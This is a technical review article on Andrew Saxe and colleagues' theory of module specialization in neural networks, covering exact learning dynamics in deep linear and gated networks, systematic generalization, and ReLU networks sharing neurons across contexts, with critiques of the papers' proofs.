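# Andrew Saxe's theory of neural module specialization and structured mixed selectivity

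## Background: modules, generalization and solvable models of learning, up to 2022

An artificial neural network computes an output from an input using many adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes the weights in small steps until the outputs are right. Usually nobody decides beforehand which part of the network will do which part of the work. Devon Jarvis, Richard Klein and Benjamin Rosman of the University of the Witwatersrand and Andrew Saxe of University College London have written two theoretical papers on how this division of labour arises.

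The first paper, *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (2023), studies networks that a designer has already divided into modules. Each module has its own weights and is meant to learn its own share of the task, and the paper examines when it actually does. The second, *Make Haste Slowly* (2025), examines why the same neurons end up serving several contexts in ordinary ReLU networks, whose neurons pass on a positive total input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. Both papers use mathematics that Saxe began to develop with other co-authors in 2013, but the question behind the first is much older.

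### New combinations of familiar parts

Systematic generalization means correctly handling new combinations of familiar parts. Jarvis and colleagues introduce it with Szabó's example that someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" very likely understands "brown cat" too, even if they have never met the phrase. A learner that knows what each word means and how to combine the meanings can do this without further experience, but one that has only stored whole phrases cannot.

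In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn used this ability as a test for theories of mind and argued against connectionism, the programme of modelling thought with neural networks. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The classical view explains this by saying that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that a network has no such parts to rearrange. Suppose it represents a belief as a set of active features: John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient. That set fits the belief that John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally, but it fits equally well with the belief that John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary. Finer features, such as "agent of loving Mary", would remove the ambiguity, but the network would need roughly as many of them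 as the language has sentences.

Fodor and Pylyshyn granted that a network could implement a classical symbol machine, but connectionism would then describe only the hardware and offer no rival account of thinking. *Systematicity redux* puts this dilemma at the centre of their challenge to connectionism. Connectionists replied with their own models, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

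Much later, Lake and Baroni (2017) addressed the dispute quantitatively in *Generalization without Systematicity*. They built SCAN, a set of 20,910 commands such as "jump around right", each with one correct sequence of actions. They trained recurrent networks, which read a command word by word, on part of the set and tested them on the rest. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the remaining ones right. When the test commands called for longer action sequences than any in training, the best score was 20.8%. In the most direct test, the training set included "jump" only on its own, but "walk", "run" and "look" in every combination. The best network then got 1.2% of the combinations with "jump" right.

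The networks did better on the same test with "turn left" in place of "jump", reaching 90.3% accuracy, probably because the turning action also occurs inside many other training sequences. When training included 32 different combined "jump" commands, they got 88.4% of the remaining ones right. They generalized gradually as examples accumulated, whereas a rule would have covered every combination at once. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) disputed whether SCAN necessarily tests strong generalization. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out that Fodor and Pylyshyn's original argument was about representations inside the system, while modern benchmarks measure only behaviour.

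### Modules by design

One remedy is to build the separation into the architecture. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) took this approach and reported substantially better results on SCAN than other recurrent networks had achieved. Neural module networks, which Jacob Andreas and colleagues introduced in 2016 for answering questions about images, take the separation further. Each module is a small network with one job, such as finding an object or comparing two things. A grammatical analysis of the question determines which modules to use and how to connect them, so a new question can use the same modules in a new arrangement.

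Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues (2018), in *Systematic Generalization*, tested how much the arrangement of modules matters. Their questions asked whether one letter or digit in an image was left of, right of, above or below another. In the hardest version, each of the 36 left-hand objects was paired with only one right-hand object in training, and the test covered all the other pairs. Three modules answered almost perfectly when they were wired as a tree, so that two could each locate an object and the third could judge the relation. When the modules were wired as a chain, they did barely better than guessing, although they had little difficulty if training included every pair. Two general-purpose networks fell in between, with error rates of about 14% and 35%.

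The researchers then let the networks learn their wiring during training. In the hardest version of the test, networks that started with a 10% probability on the tree ended with 8% or less, and their error rates were between 32% and 48%. In another experiment, the researchers fixed the tree but let each module learn which words of the question to attend to. The average error was 27%, and it fell to 2.8% once each object had two partners in training. Training could find the right arrangement when the data favored it strongly enough, but it often failed to do so when generalization most depended on that arrangement. How finely the work is divided also matters. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021), modules dedicated to a sub-task did better on a more biased version of the same test than modules shared across all sub-tasks.

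In *Is a Modular Architecture Enough?*, Mittal, Bengio and Lajoie (2022) measured the problem in about 20,000 trained models. Each task had between 2 and 32 rules. In the simplest kind of task, each rule is a particular weighted sum of two input numbers, and a label in the input indicates which rule applies. They compared an undivided network, modular networks with as many modules as rules, and a reference network in which they assigned each rule its own module. The reference network performed best in most comparisons, with the clearest gains when there were many rules. Modular networks that had to learn the assignment outperformed the undivided network only slightly. Some of their modules were barely used while others handled several rules, a problem the paper calls collapse. Collapse and poor specialization both worsened as the number of rules increased. Choosing modules from the rule label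 alone, without the distracting input numbers, helped only a little.

These tasks are artificial, with an endless supply of fresh data, and the margins may well differ in practical systems. The advantage of artificial tasks is that the experimenter knows the correct division. Training did not find that division, even though the modular networks could represent it.

### A network with an exact solution

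A formula for the whole course of training would help explain such failures, but nobody can write one for most networks. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived one for the deep linear network, which has a hidden layer between input and output but no nonlinearity. An input x passes through a weight matrix W¹ to the hidden layer and through a second matrix W² to the output, giving ŷ = W²W¹x. The product of two matrices is another matrix, so the hidden layer adds nothing to what the network can compute, but it does change how the network learns.

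Put the P training inputs in the columns of a matrix X and the target outputs in the columns of Y. Gradient descent moves every weight by a small step in the direction that most reduces the squared error. If the steps are small, the data influence training only through two tables of averages:

Σˣ = XXᵀ/P and Σʸˣ = YXᵀ/P.

Σˣ is the input correlation, which records how input features vary together, and Σʸˣ is the input-output correlation, which records how each output feature varies with each input feature. The weights then follow

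τ dW¹/dt = W²ᵀ(Σʸˣ − W²W¹Σˣ)

τ dW²/dt = (Σʸˣ − W²W¹Σˣ)W¹ᵀ,

where τ is a time constant, larger for a smaller learning rate. The bracket holds whatever part of the input-output correlation the network does not yet reproduce. In each equation the other layer's weights multiply that bracket. This is why learning is nonlinear even though the network is linear.

The singular value decomposition Σʸˣ = USVᵀ decouples the equations by splitting the input-output correlation into independent patterns, or modes. Each mode pairs an input direction (a column of V) with an output direction (a column of U), and its strength is the singular value λ on the diagonal of S. If the same input directions also diagonalize the input correlation, so that Σˣ = VDVᵀ, then the diagonal entries δ of D are the input variances along those directions.

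*A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2018) illustrates the modes with a network that learns the properties of a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. In the version that Jarvis and colleagues use, all four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own, such as flight or bark. The strongest mode covers what all four share. The next separates animals from plants, and the last two separate canary from salmon and oak from rose. Their singular values are in the ratio 2.65 : 1.73 : 1 : 1.

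If the weights line up with these directions, the matrix equations break into separate pairs, one pair per mode. Let a be the mode's strength in the first layer and b its strength in the second:

τ da/dt = b(λ − abδ) and τ db/dt = a(λ − abδ).

When a and b are equal, their product ω = ab, the strength of the mode in the network as a whole, obeys

τ dω/dt = 2ω(λ − δω).

The bracket is again the remaining error, and growth stops when ω reaches λ/δ, the correct value. The factor ω in front makes growth feed on itself, so a mode that starts near zero hardly moves for a while, then rises steeply and levels off. With initial strength ω₀ the full curve is

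ω(t) = (λ/δ) / [1 − (1 − λ/(δω₀)) exp(−2λt/τ)],

and the mode reaches half its final strength at

t½ = (τ/2λ) ln(λ/(δω₀) − 1).

With ω₀ = 0.001 and δ = 1, a mode with λ = 2 reaches half its final strength at (τ/4) ln 1999, about 1.9 time constants, and a mode with λ = 1 does so at (τ/2) ln 999, about 3.5. When the strong mode is halfway, the weak one has only about 4% of its final strength; when the weak one is halfway, the strong one is practically complete. The singular value has the most influence on the timing because it appears outside the logarithm, while the input variance and the starting point appear only inside it. Without a hidden layer, both modes would start growing at once and get halfway together, after about 0.7 time constants. In the example of the four living things, a deep network therefore first learns what they all share, then tells animals from plants, and only afterwards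 tells one animal from the other. Children also generally learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

The exact solution requires initial weights that are small and roughly balanced between the layers. The weights must also align with the singular vectors of the data, which they tend to do early in training if they start small and random. Finally, the two correlations must share the input directions V. Jarvis and colleagues show that otherwise an extra matrix stays in the equations and the modes no longer separate. A network with fewer hidden neurons than modes learns only the strongest modes. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli checked the formula against linear networks that started from small random weights and against a nonlinear network on the same task. The formula approximated both reasonably well, though they warned that for nonlinear networks the agreement probably depends on the problem.

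Small initial weights also put a network in the feature learning regime, in which the hidden layer changes to fit the task. A very wide network with large initial weights can learn lazily instead. Its random hidden layer is already varied enough to fit the training data, so that layer barely changes, and the error declines along a simple exponential curve.

### Gates, pathways and the neural race

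A linear network cannot learn a task in which the right response to an input depends on context. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022), in *The Neural Race Reduction*, extended the theory to such tasks with the gated deep linear network, which has linear pathways from input to output and gates that switch parts of the network on or off for each example. The active part is linear on any single example, but the network as a whole is nonlinear because different examples use different parts. A ReLU neuron can be described the same way, since its output is its total input times a gate that is 1 when the total is positive and 0 otherwise. With four pathways, each open on one example, a gated network solves the exclusive-or task (respond when exactly one of two inputs is on), which no linear network can do. Its calculated learning curve closely follows that of a ReLU network trained from small weights.

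In the learning equations the gates appear only inside the correlations. For a pathway p,

Σʸˣ(p) = the average of gₚ y xᵀ over all examples,

where gₚ is 1 if the pathway is open on that example and 0 if it is closed. Examples behind a closed gate drop out, so every pathway learns as a deep linear network would on an effective dataset of its own. Take the mode from before with λ = 2 and δ = 1, and open its pathway on only half of the examples, chosen so that the correlations within that half match those of the whole. Both averages halve, to λ = 1 and δ = 0.5. The final strength is still 2, but the time to reach half of it doubles, from 1.9 to 3.8 time constants.

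Pathways can also have weight matrices in common. Under the same alignment conditions, the strength Bₑ of a mode in one weight matrix e follows

τ dBₑ/dt = Σₚ Cₚ [S(p) − Σⱼ Bⱼ D(j,p)].

The first sum runs over all pathways p through that matrix, and Cₚ is the product of the mode's strengths along the rest of the pathway. S(p) and D(j,p) replace λ and δ. The second sum runs over every pathway j that ends at the same output, and Bⱼ is the mode's strength along that whole pathway. This is the neural race reduction. A matrix learns quickly if many pathways run through it or if the correlations in those pathways' datasets are strong. The pathways race because the bracket contains the error left after all pathways to that output have contributed. When two pathways are open on the same examples, the one that grows first removes the error that the other would have learned from.

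Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen analyzed a routing task, in which a network must apply the same mapping from any of M input domains to any of M output domains. The network could give each of the M² routes its own pathway or send them all through one shared hidden layer. Both solutions fit the training data perfectly, but the shared layer learns faster because every route trains it, not just one. With ten input and ten output domains, the coefficient in the growth equation for the hidden weights is a hundred times larger for the shared layer than for a dedicated pathway, so the network learns the shared solution.

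Sharing then lets the network generalize to routes left out of training. Because it represents an input the same way whichever domain the input arrives on, it can send that input to an output domain never paired with that input domain in training. Training had to include roughly 40% of the routes, since with fewer the shared solution was not reliably learned fast enough to dominate. The threshold was similar when the researchers used transformed versions of handwritten digits and small photographs. The initial weights also had to be small. Networks with large initial weights, in the lazy regime, did just as well on the trained routes, but they kept a separate random representation for each domain and failed on the untrained routes.

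In all this work, the researchers chose the gates and treated them as part of the data. With the 2022 theory, they could work out which of several proposed gating schemes would learn fastest, but they had no procedure for finding the one that a network without explicit gates would settle into.

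## 2023: when separate modules learn compositional structure

To find out why modules so often fail to specialize, Jarvis and colleagues simplified the problem enough to solve it exactly. They used deep linear networks as modules and designed a family of datasets in which every task has at least two correct solutions, only one of which works on new items.

### A task with two solutions

In the paper's example, an agent must find its way to one of eight objects. A command gives the object's position in a list and its size, shape and colour, each of which has two possible values. The agent must produce a sequence of left and right turns, plus one memorized behaviour unique to that object. It can work out the turns from the size, shape and colour, or look them up by list position. Both methods give the same answers for the eight objects in the dataset.

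Five numbers define each dataset in the family:

- n_x is the number of compositional input features. Each feature is +1 or −1, and every combination occurs once, so there are N = 2^n_x items.
- n_y is the number of those features that the network must reproduce as compositional outputs.
- k_x and k_y are the numbers of blocks of identity codes in the input and the output. A block has one entry for each item, which is on for that item only.
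- r is the value of an identity code when it is on.

The correct compositional output is a copy of some of the input features, but this does not make the task easier to learn. Shuffling or rotating the compositional outputs changes only the directions of the modes, not their singular values, so a network learning a scrambled version of the task follows the same learning curves.

### Learning the simple part on its own

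Under the paper's Definition 3.1, a network generalizes systematically if it identifies and learns a part of the dataset whose correlation matrix has lower rank than that of the whole dataset. The rank is the number of independent patterns in the matrix. The three features of the eight objects have rank 3, while the whole dataset has rank 8 because every object has an identity code that is independent of the others.

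Rank matters because a linear network needs as many independent examples as there are patterns to learn. Suppose a module has only the three features as inputs and the compositional outputs as targets. Three objects are enough to train it unless two of them are exact opposites, such as a large red square and a small blue circle. If the objects are drawn at random, the probability that the second is not the opposite of the first is 6/7, and the probability that the third is not the opposite of either is then 4/6, so three objects suffice 57% of the time. Four suffice 91% of the time and five always do. Learning the identity codes requires all eight objects, since seven of the codes contain no information about the eighth. The gap widens as features are added. With four features there are 16 objects, and in simulated draws five of them sufficed about 85% of the time.

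Jarvis and colleagues then trained undivided linear networks on three of eight items and tested them on the other five, averaging over 50 runs. With only compositional features in the input and output, the networks generalized. With only identity codes, the test error did not fall at all. With both kinds of feature on both sides, the networks generalized poorly even on the compositional outputs, although the larger problem still contained the one they had solved before. The most informative case differed from the successful one only in having identity codes among the inputs, and the networks again failed to rely on the compositional features alone. Jarvis and colleagues do not count even the successful case as systematic generalization, because the networks had no other features to separate the compositional ones from.

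### Why a dense network mixes the two solutions

The exact solution for deep linear networks shows where the mixing comes from. Every dataset in the family has three kinds of mode. A used-feature mode carries a feature that the compositional output depends on, while an unused-feature mode carries one that appears in the input but not in the compositional output. The item modes carry whatever distinguishes individual items beyond their features. The table gives the singular values of all three, with numbers for the paper's main worked case: n_x = 3, n_y = 1, k_x = 3, k_y = 1 and r = 1.

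| Mode | How many | Singular value | Worked case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used feature | n_y | √[(N + k_x r²)(N + k_y r²)] / N | 1 mode, 1.24 |
| Unused feature | n_x − n_y | √[(N + k_x r²) k_y r²] / N | 2 modes, 0.41 |
| Item | N − n_x | √(k_x k_y) r² / N | 5 modes, 0.22 |

(An appendix to the paper gives the first two counts the other way round. This looks like a slip, since the paper's own equations for the learned mapping require the counts shown here.)

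The used compositional feature has the largest singular value, so the network learns it first, about three times as fast as the unused ones and nearly six times as fast as the item modes. Simulated networks followed the predicted curves closely.

It does not, because the used-feature mode is itself a mixture. Give the identity code of every large object a weight of +1 and that of every small object a weight of −1, and the codes together reproduce size exactly. Within the dataset, size and this combination of codes are perfectly correlated. Gradient descent strengthens both, in proportion to how strongly each is present in the input. After training, the compositional output comes from two sources:

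share from the feature itself = N / (N + k_x r²)

share from identity codes = k_x r² / (N + k_x r²).

In the worked case these are 8/11 and 3/11. The weight from the feature to the output is 8/11. Each of the 24 identity inputs has a weight of 1/11 or −1/11, and the three that are on for any given item contribute the remaining 3/11.

The mixture also has a smaller sum of squared weights than the clean solution. The clean solution uses the feature alone, with one weight of 1, so its sum is 1. The squares of the mixture's 25 weights add up to about 0.73 (8/11), because dividing the weight among many inputs reduces the sum. Gradient descent from very small weights ends at the solution with the smallest sum of squares. Stopping training early would not give a cleaner solution either, because both contributions belong to the same mode and grow together, in a ratio of 8 to 3 throughout training.

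Jarvis and colleagues state in Observation 5.1 that a dense network cannot learn a systematic mapping between the compositional parts of any dataset in the family. They prove this by splitting the learned mapping into four blocks, one for each pairing of input type and output type, and measuring the size of each. Whenever the block from features to compositional outputs has a size above zero, so does the block from identity codes to compositional outputs. The block from features to identity outputs also has a size above zero, which they treat as another failure to be systematic.

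The result does not seem to depend on gradient descent. The paper also reports simulations of four other learning rules: Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between neurons that are active together; an anti-Hebbian version of it; a contrastive version; and a rule related to predictive coding. The networks learned at different speeds but arrived at the same modes with the same final strengths. The paper extends this conclusion to the whole two-parameter family that includes the four rules, which is plausible but goes beyond the simulations.

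### Dividing the outputs, then the inputs as well

If the compositional and identity outputs have separate hidden layers but both modules still receive the whole input, each module learns as a dense network would on a smaller dataset. The formulas then apply with k_y = 0 for the compositional module, and progress on one output no longer implies progress on the other. "On the Specialization of Neural Modules" calls this a step towards systematicity, but the mapping is still not systematic because identity codes in the input still feed the compositional output (Observation 6.1).

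For the compositional output, the equations for the output-split network give the same final shares as before, 8/11 and 3/11, because the share formulas contain k_x but not k_y. The number of identity codes in the output affects how fast the mode grows but not its final value. The paper also considers imperfect partitions, in which some blocks of identity outputs end up in the compositional module. It shows that such a module couples its outputs just as a dense network does, and concludes that only a perfect allocation lets the module specialize. The coupling result is correct, but the compositional output ends up with the same weights under a perfect output split, an imperfect one or none.

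Dividing the inputs changes the result. In the fully split network, one module connects compositional inputs to compositional outputs and the other connects identity codes to identity codes. This network is systematic (Observation 6.2) because it lacks the connections that could carry the unwanted influence. The compositional module gives the feature its full weight of 1 and can learn from three well-chosen objects out of eight.

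The theory specifies what information a module must not receive, but not how a designer could exclude it without already knowing the answer. The paper illustrates the difficulty with images of cars. A module meant to recognize red will not specialize in red if a Ferrari logo appears in many of its training images, because the logo also predicts the label. If many red things in the training set are labelled "car", the module will also learn the typical features of cars, and will rely on them when another part of the system later uses it to find a red ball. Whether this is a failure depends on the task, since a module that recognizes Ferraris is useful if every test image contains one.

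Sparsity, meaning a preference for few active connections or neurons, might be an alternative to a hand-made partition. "On the Specialization of Neural Modules" suggests it as a direction for future work, and the worked example shows why it might help. If the weights are measured by their absolute values instead of their squares, the mixed solution totals 32/11, or about 2.9, while the clean solution still totals 1. A strong enough sparsity penalty would therefore favor dropping the identity codes in a dense network. Observation 5.1 does not rule this out, since it covers training without such a penalty.

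### How much "impossible" means

The proof of Observation 5.1 requires the identity codes to have exactly zero influence. Definition 3.1 does not obviously require this, and the size of the influence varies greatly within the family. In the worked case, the codes supply 27% of the compositional output. With ten features, one block of identity codes and r = 1, they supply 1/1025 of it, or about 0.1%. Even with the three blocks of the worked case, the share falls below 1% once there are nine features. A dense network trained on all the items of the ten-feature dataset fails the test only because that 0.1% is not exactly zero.

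The error that a nonzero share causes on new items can also be calculated. Suppose the network in the worked case is trained on only four of the eight objects, chosen so that the three features are uncorrelated among them. The number of training items replaces N, and the feature ends up with a weight of 4/7. On the trained objects, the identity codes make up the rest. A new object's codes have had no training and contribute nothing, so the output for it is 4/7 of the correct value. This error is substantial if the exact value matters, but if the output stands for a left or right turn and only its sign matters, the dense network gets all four new objects right. Conditions were less favorable in the three-item simulations, where r was 2 and a single block of codes therefore had a strength of 4 against three training items. Outputs for new items in those simulations fell well short of the correct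 size.

Jarvis, Klein and colleagues have since softened their dichotomy. *Compositionality and systematicity emerge from iterated learning in deep linear networks* (2026) studies generations of networks in which each learns from the outputs of the one before. Over several generations the output labels became more compositional, provided the networks were deep, but the procedure could not uncover regularity in the input features. Networks ignored input features that do not generalize only when the dataset was extremely large. Jarvis and colleagues call the result "weak systematic generalization". The share formula from 2023 already suggests this, since the identity codes lose influence in proportion as the number of distinct items grows.

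Another objection is that real inputs seldom come with a ready-made code for each item. *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* (Lippl and Stachenfeld, 2024) suggests that a nonlinear network can create its own. The paper analyzes kernel models, which correspond to networks in the lazy regime. When an input has two components, such as a colour and a shape, the model's output on a training item is the sum of a value for the colour, a value for the shape, and a value for that particular pair. The value for the pair behaves like an identity code. It helps fit the training data but is missing for any new pair, so the model loses part of the answer even when it has found the right rule. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorization leak and cite the 2023 paper for a related phenomenon. Their theory also captured the behaviour of several kinds of deep image network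 on tasks with the same structure.

If this is right, adding more examples of familiar combinations should help less than adding new combinations. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) found this pattern in vision models. Accuracy fell by 27–95% on unseen combinations of visual concepts. Training on a greater variety of combinations improved generalization, but increasing the amount of data alone did not solve the problem. Similarly, in the linear theory, repeating the same items leaves the shares unchanged, while adding distinct items shifts them towards the feature.

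### A test with handwritten numbers

To test whether their results hold beyond linear networks, Jarvis and colleagues placed three handwritten digits side by side to form a number from 0 to 999. They trained a convolutional network, the standard type for images, to give each number two labels. The compositional label has 30 entries, ten for each digit position. The other label has 1,000 entries, one for each whole number, so it serves as an identity code in the output. The dense version used one set of convolutional layers for both labels, while the split version used two parallel sets, each half the size and responsible for one label. Both versions used ReLU neurons and started from small random weights, and the researchers averaged the results over ten runs.

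The dense network could not finish learning the digits until its error on the whole-number label was low. The split network learned the digits sooner and independently of the whole-number label. But because the digit task did not share a hidden layer with the whole-number task, the split network had difficulty even memorizing the whole numbers, and its error on that label stayed at about 40% of its initial value however long training lasted.

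Neither network could predict the whole-number label on test images, because the numbers shown were absent from training and the networks had nothing to learn their labels from. On the digits, both networks generalized equally well at first. The split network then reached a test error near zero and stayed there, while the dense network ended up with a far higher test error.

This is good evidence that two tasks can interfere in a shared hidden layer, but it is not evidence that modules need a full partition, because the split network divides only the outputs. Both halves receive the complete image, which is not a systematic arrangement under Observation 6.1, yet the digit half generalized almost perfectly. The images also contain no separate input that identifies the number as a whole, so the competing cue central to the linear analysis is largely absent.

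The linear theory also does not predict the benefit of the split. In a linear network whose weights start close to zero, every update to the first layer is a combination of training inputs. Only one mapping built from such combinations fits the training targets for a given output exactly, and it is the same whatever other outputs share the hidden layer. Splitting the outputs therefore cannot change how well a fully trained linear network does on new items. It would not speed up learning of the compositional output either. In the worked case, the singular value of the used-feature mode drops slightly, from 1.24 to 1.17, when the identity outputs move to a separate module. The dense network most likely did worse on the digits because of its ReLU neurons, whose gates depend on weights that both tasks were changing.

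## 2025: why ReLU networks share neurons across contexts

In the 2022 theory of gated networks, the researchers supplied the gates. In a ReLU network, each neuron's gate depends on its incoming weights, which change throughout training. *Make Haste Slowly* therefore finds a gated network that behaves exactly like a given ReLU network and solves the gated one instead.

### A gated twin for every ReLU network

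Jarvis and colleagues call this twin a Rectified Linear Network, or ReLN. It is the gated deep linear network for which

gated output(x, t) = ReLU output(x, t)

for every training input x and every moment t of training.

Every ReLU network has such a twin. A ReLU neuron is in effect a gated linear neuron, so a linear neuron whose gate copies the ReLU neuron's on-off state on every input will give the same output. The same construction works in deeper networks. A copy made this way explains nothing, because a network with hundreds of neurons could need hundreds of different gates. The ReLN becomes useful when many neurons share the same on-off pattern, because a few pathways can then represent the whole hidden layer.

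Other papers give independent reasons to expect such grouping. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) describes earlier findings that groups of neurons in shallow networks end up with the same activations, apart from a scaling factor. *Implicit Bias of SGD in Multivariate ReLU Networks* (2026) analyzes extremely wide networks with one hidden layer, trained with random noise and a penalty on large weights. By the end of training, the neurons' incoming weights point in a finite number of directions, and each direction gives a different pattern of signs on the training inputs. Neither result guarantees a small number of groups. *The Sign Code* (2026) reviews and extends another line of research that also separates a network's gates from its weights and studies the on-off patterns separately.

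### Two ways to solve exclusive-or

The first test of the idea is a version of the exclusive-or task with a shortcut. The task has four examples with three inputs each. The first two inputs are each +1 or −1, and the target is +1 if they differ and −1 if they are the same. The third input is Δ when the target is +1 and −Δ when it is −1. At Δ = 0 no linear boundary separates the two classes, but for any larger Δ the third input alone determines the target.

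Jarvis and colleagues compared two gating schemes. One has a pathway for the two positive examples and a pathway for the two negative ones. Within each pair, the first two inputs cancel out of the input-output correlation, leaving only the third. Both pathways learn the same weight for it, so the boundary is linear. The other scheme has one pathway per example and uses all three inputs. The singular values are

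linear scheme: λ = Δ/2

one pathway per example: λ = √(1/8 + Δ²/16).

With very small initial weights, learning time is almost inversely proportional to the singular value λ, so the scheme with the larger λ learns faster. The two singular values are equal when 4Δ² = 2 + Δ², which gives Δ = √(2/3), or about 0.82. At Δ = 0.5 they are 0.25 for the linear scheme and 0.375 for separate pathways, so separate pathways learn about one and a half times as fast. At Δ = 0.9 they are 0.45 and 0.42, so the linear scheme learns slightly faster.

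Simulated ReLU networks with 128 hidden neurons followed the loss curve of whichever scheme was faster, so below the crossover they learned a nonlinear boundary even though a linear one would have worked. ReLU neurons can produce the necessary gates. A neuron whose weights point towards one example gets an input of 2 + Δ² from that example, −Δ² from two of the others and Δ² − 2 from the last, so for any Δ between 0 and √2 only that first example activates it.

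(An appendix to the paper gives the input variance for a single-example pathway as 1/8 + Δ²/16, which is the square of the singular value. The correct variance is (2 + Δ²)/4. With the printed value the loss would end at −3/2, which is impossible for a squared error, and with the correct one it ends at zero. The crossover is unaffected.)

With other data, the nonlinearity can have no effect on learning. In *When Are Bias-Free ReLU Networks Effectively Linear Networks?*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) identified symmetry conditions in the data under which two-layer ReLU networks without constant offsets learn exactly as linear networks do.

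### Eight items in three contexts

The main task requires a network to give different answers about the same item in different contexts. Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2024) had already used it in *A Mathematical Theory of Context Controlled Semantic Development* to model how children learn which facts matter when. Each of eight items appears in three contexts, making 24 examples. The input has one entry for each item and one for each context, and each example turns on exactly one item entry and one context entry.

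The outputs are properties of the items, grouped into blocks. One block applies in every context and forms a hierarchy. All the items are alive, only the animals move, and only the birds have feathers. The other three blocks each apply in one context and must stay off in the other two. A linear network can only add a contribution from the item to a contribution from the context, so it cannot make a change of context add or remove a property for one item but not another.

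The researchers trained a ReLU network with one hidden layer of 700 neurons, starting from tiny weights and with nothing in the training to favor or discourage context-specific neurons. They found that a gated network with four pathways reproduced its behaviour:

- A common pathway is always on and receives both the item and the context.
- Three contextual pathways are each on in two of the three contexts. They receive only the item.

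All four pathways connect to all the outputs, including those that should be off. The common pathway learns first and finds the best linear approximation. The contextual pathways then learn what is left over.

An example shows how they work together. Suppose half of the items have a certain property in context 1, and no item has it in any other context. The table shows how the network produces the right output for an item that has the property.

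| Source | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common pathway | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| Pathway for contexts 1 and 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | off |
| Pathway for contexts 1 and 3 | 1/6 | off | 1/6 |
| Pathway for contexts 2 and 3 | off | −1/3 | −1/3 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first two contextual pathways add 1/6 in context 1, where it is needed, but also in contexts 2 and 3, where it is an error. The last pathway removes that error and the one left by the common pathway. No single pathway represents "this property in context 1", because each is active in a context where the property is absent.

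The gated network's loss curve and the curve calculated from the theory both closely matched the ReLU network's. The two networks' sample outputs agreed both during training and at the end. At an intermediate stage, both networks made the same kind of mistake, such as predicting that every bird can fly. To compare the hidden layers, the researchers used multidimensional scaling, which maps similar activity patterns close together. The two networks' maps were nearly identical, and both arranged the eight items differently in each context.

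The researchers also tried a more obviously modular network, with a common pathway and one pathway for each context. This network can also represent the correct solution. In the example, its contextual pathways would add 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6. But it learned more slowly than the ReLU network, and their loss curves did not match. When the researchers trained all six contextual pathways together with the common one, the three that were each on in only one context remained inactive. They concluded that the ReLU network has no context-specific neurons.

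### Why sharing should be faster

The paper explains this sharing through the neural race. The argument relies mainly on a version of Cauchy's interlacing theorem, which implies that removing rows or columns from a matrix cannot increase its largest singular value. In the input-output correlation matrix, rows correspond to outputs and columns to inputs, so a pathway cut off from some inputs or outputs cannot have a stronger leading mode than one connected to all of them.

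For example, with two inputs, two outputs and a correlation matrix whose entries are all 1, the largest singular value is 2. Removing one output reduces it to √2, so the leading mode takes about 1.4 times as long to learn.

A similar argument applies to examples. All inputs and targets in this task are zero or positive, so each additional example can only add to the correlation that the common pathway learns from. A pathway that is open on all 24 examples therefore has the strongest possible leading mode, which explains why the common pathway emerges first.

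Neither argument applies to the choice between one-context and two-context pathways. Once the common pathway has converged, the remaining error for each item sums to zero across the three contexts, as 1/3, −1/6 and −1/6 do in the example. A pathway open in contexts 1 and 2 therefore learns from the exact negative of the signal that a pathway open only in context 3 would learn from. The two signals have identical singular values, so the interlacing theorem gives no ranking of the two pathways.

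### Gaps in the uniqueness proof

Matching loss curves identifies the ReLU network's gates only if no other gating scheme produces the same curve. Jarvis and colleagues address this with two formal results. Lemma 4.1 states that, on this task, a neuron in a single hidden layer must either be switched by the context alone or be active on just one example. Proposition 4.2 states that only one gating scheme, apart from rearrangements of the neurons, reproduces the ReLU network's loss curve, and that this scheme learns fastest.

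The proof of the lemma considers two items in two contexts. Let a and b be a neuron's weights from items 1 and 2, and c and d its weights from contexts 1 and 2. Suppose the neuron is on for item 2 in context 1 and for item 1 in context 2, and off for the other two combinations. Then b + c and a + d are both positive, so a + b + c + d is positive. But a + c and b + d are both zero or negative, so the same sum cannot be positive. The argument is sound, but it rules out only this checkerboard pattern and its mirror image.

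Weights of a = 1, b = −1, c = 2 and d = 0 give total inputs of 3 and 1 for the two items in context 1, and 1 and −1 in context 2. This neuron is on for three of the four examples, which the lemma does not allow. The full list of 16 patterns looks like this:

| The neuron is on for | Patterns | Possible for a ReLU neuron | Allowed by the lemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples or none | 2 | Yes | Yes |
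| One context | 2 | Yes | Yes |
| One example | 4 | Yes | Yes |
| One item in both contexts | 2 | Yes | No |
| Three examples | 4 | Yes | No |
| A checkerboard | 2 | No | No |

The lemma leaves out more patterns as the task grows. With eight items and three contexts, a neuron can have any of 354,106 patterns, but the lemma allows only 32 of them.

The paper's separate reason for excluding neurons switched by the item alone is also mistaken. It argues that no linear map from context to output could then solve the task, but each item has only three contexts, each with its own input entry, so a linear map can assign any output to each of them. Three neurons per item are enough. Give each neuron a weight of 4 from its own item, −4 from every other item, and 1 from one context, using a different context for each of the three. For its own item, each neuron then outputs 5 in one context and 4 in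 the other two, and for every other item it outputs zero. Suitable output weights can turn these three activities into any required answers. Such a network would probably learn slowly, since each group of neurons learns from only three examples, but the proof does not show this.

Proposition 4.2 has the same gaps because its argument considers only the gates that the lemma allows. Its last step compares one-context with two-context pathways by simulation. This can show which of the two schemes learns faster on a particular dataset, but it cannot rule out a third scheme that would match the ReLU network equally well.

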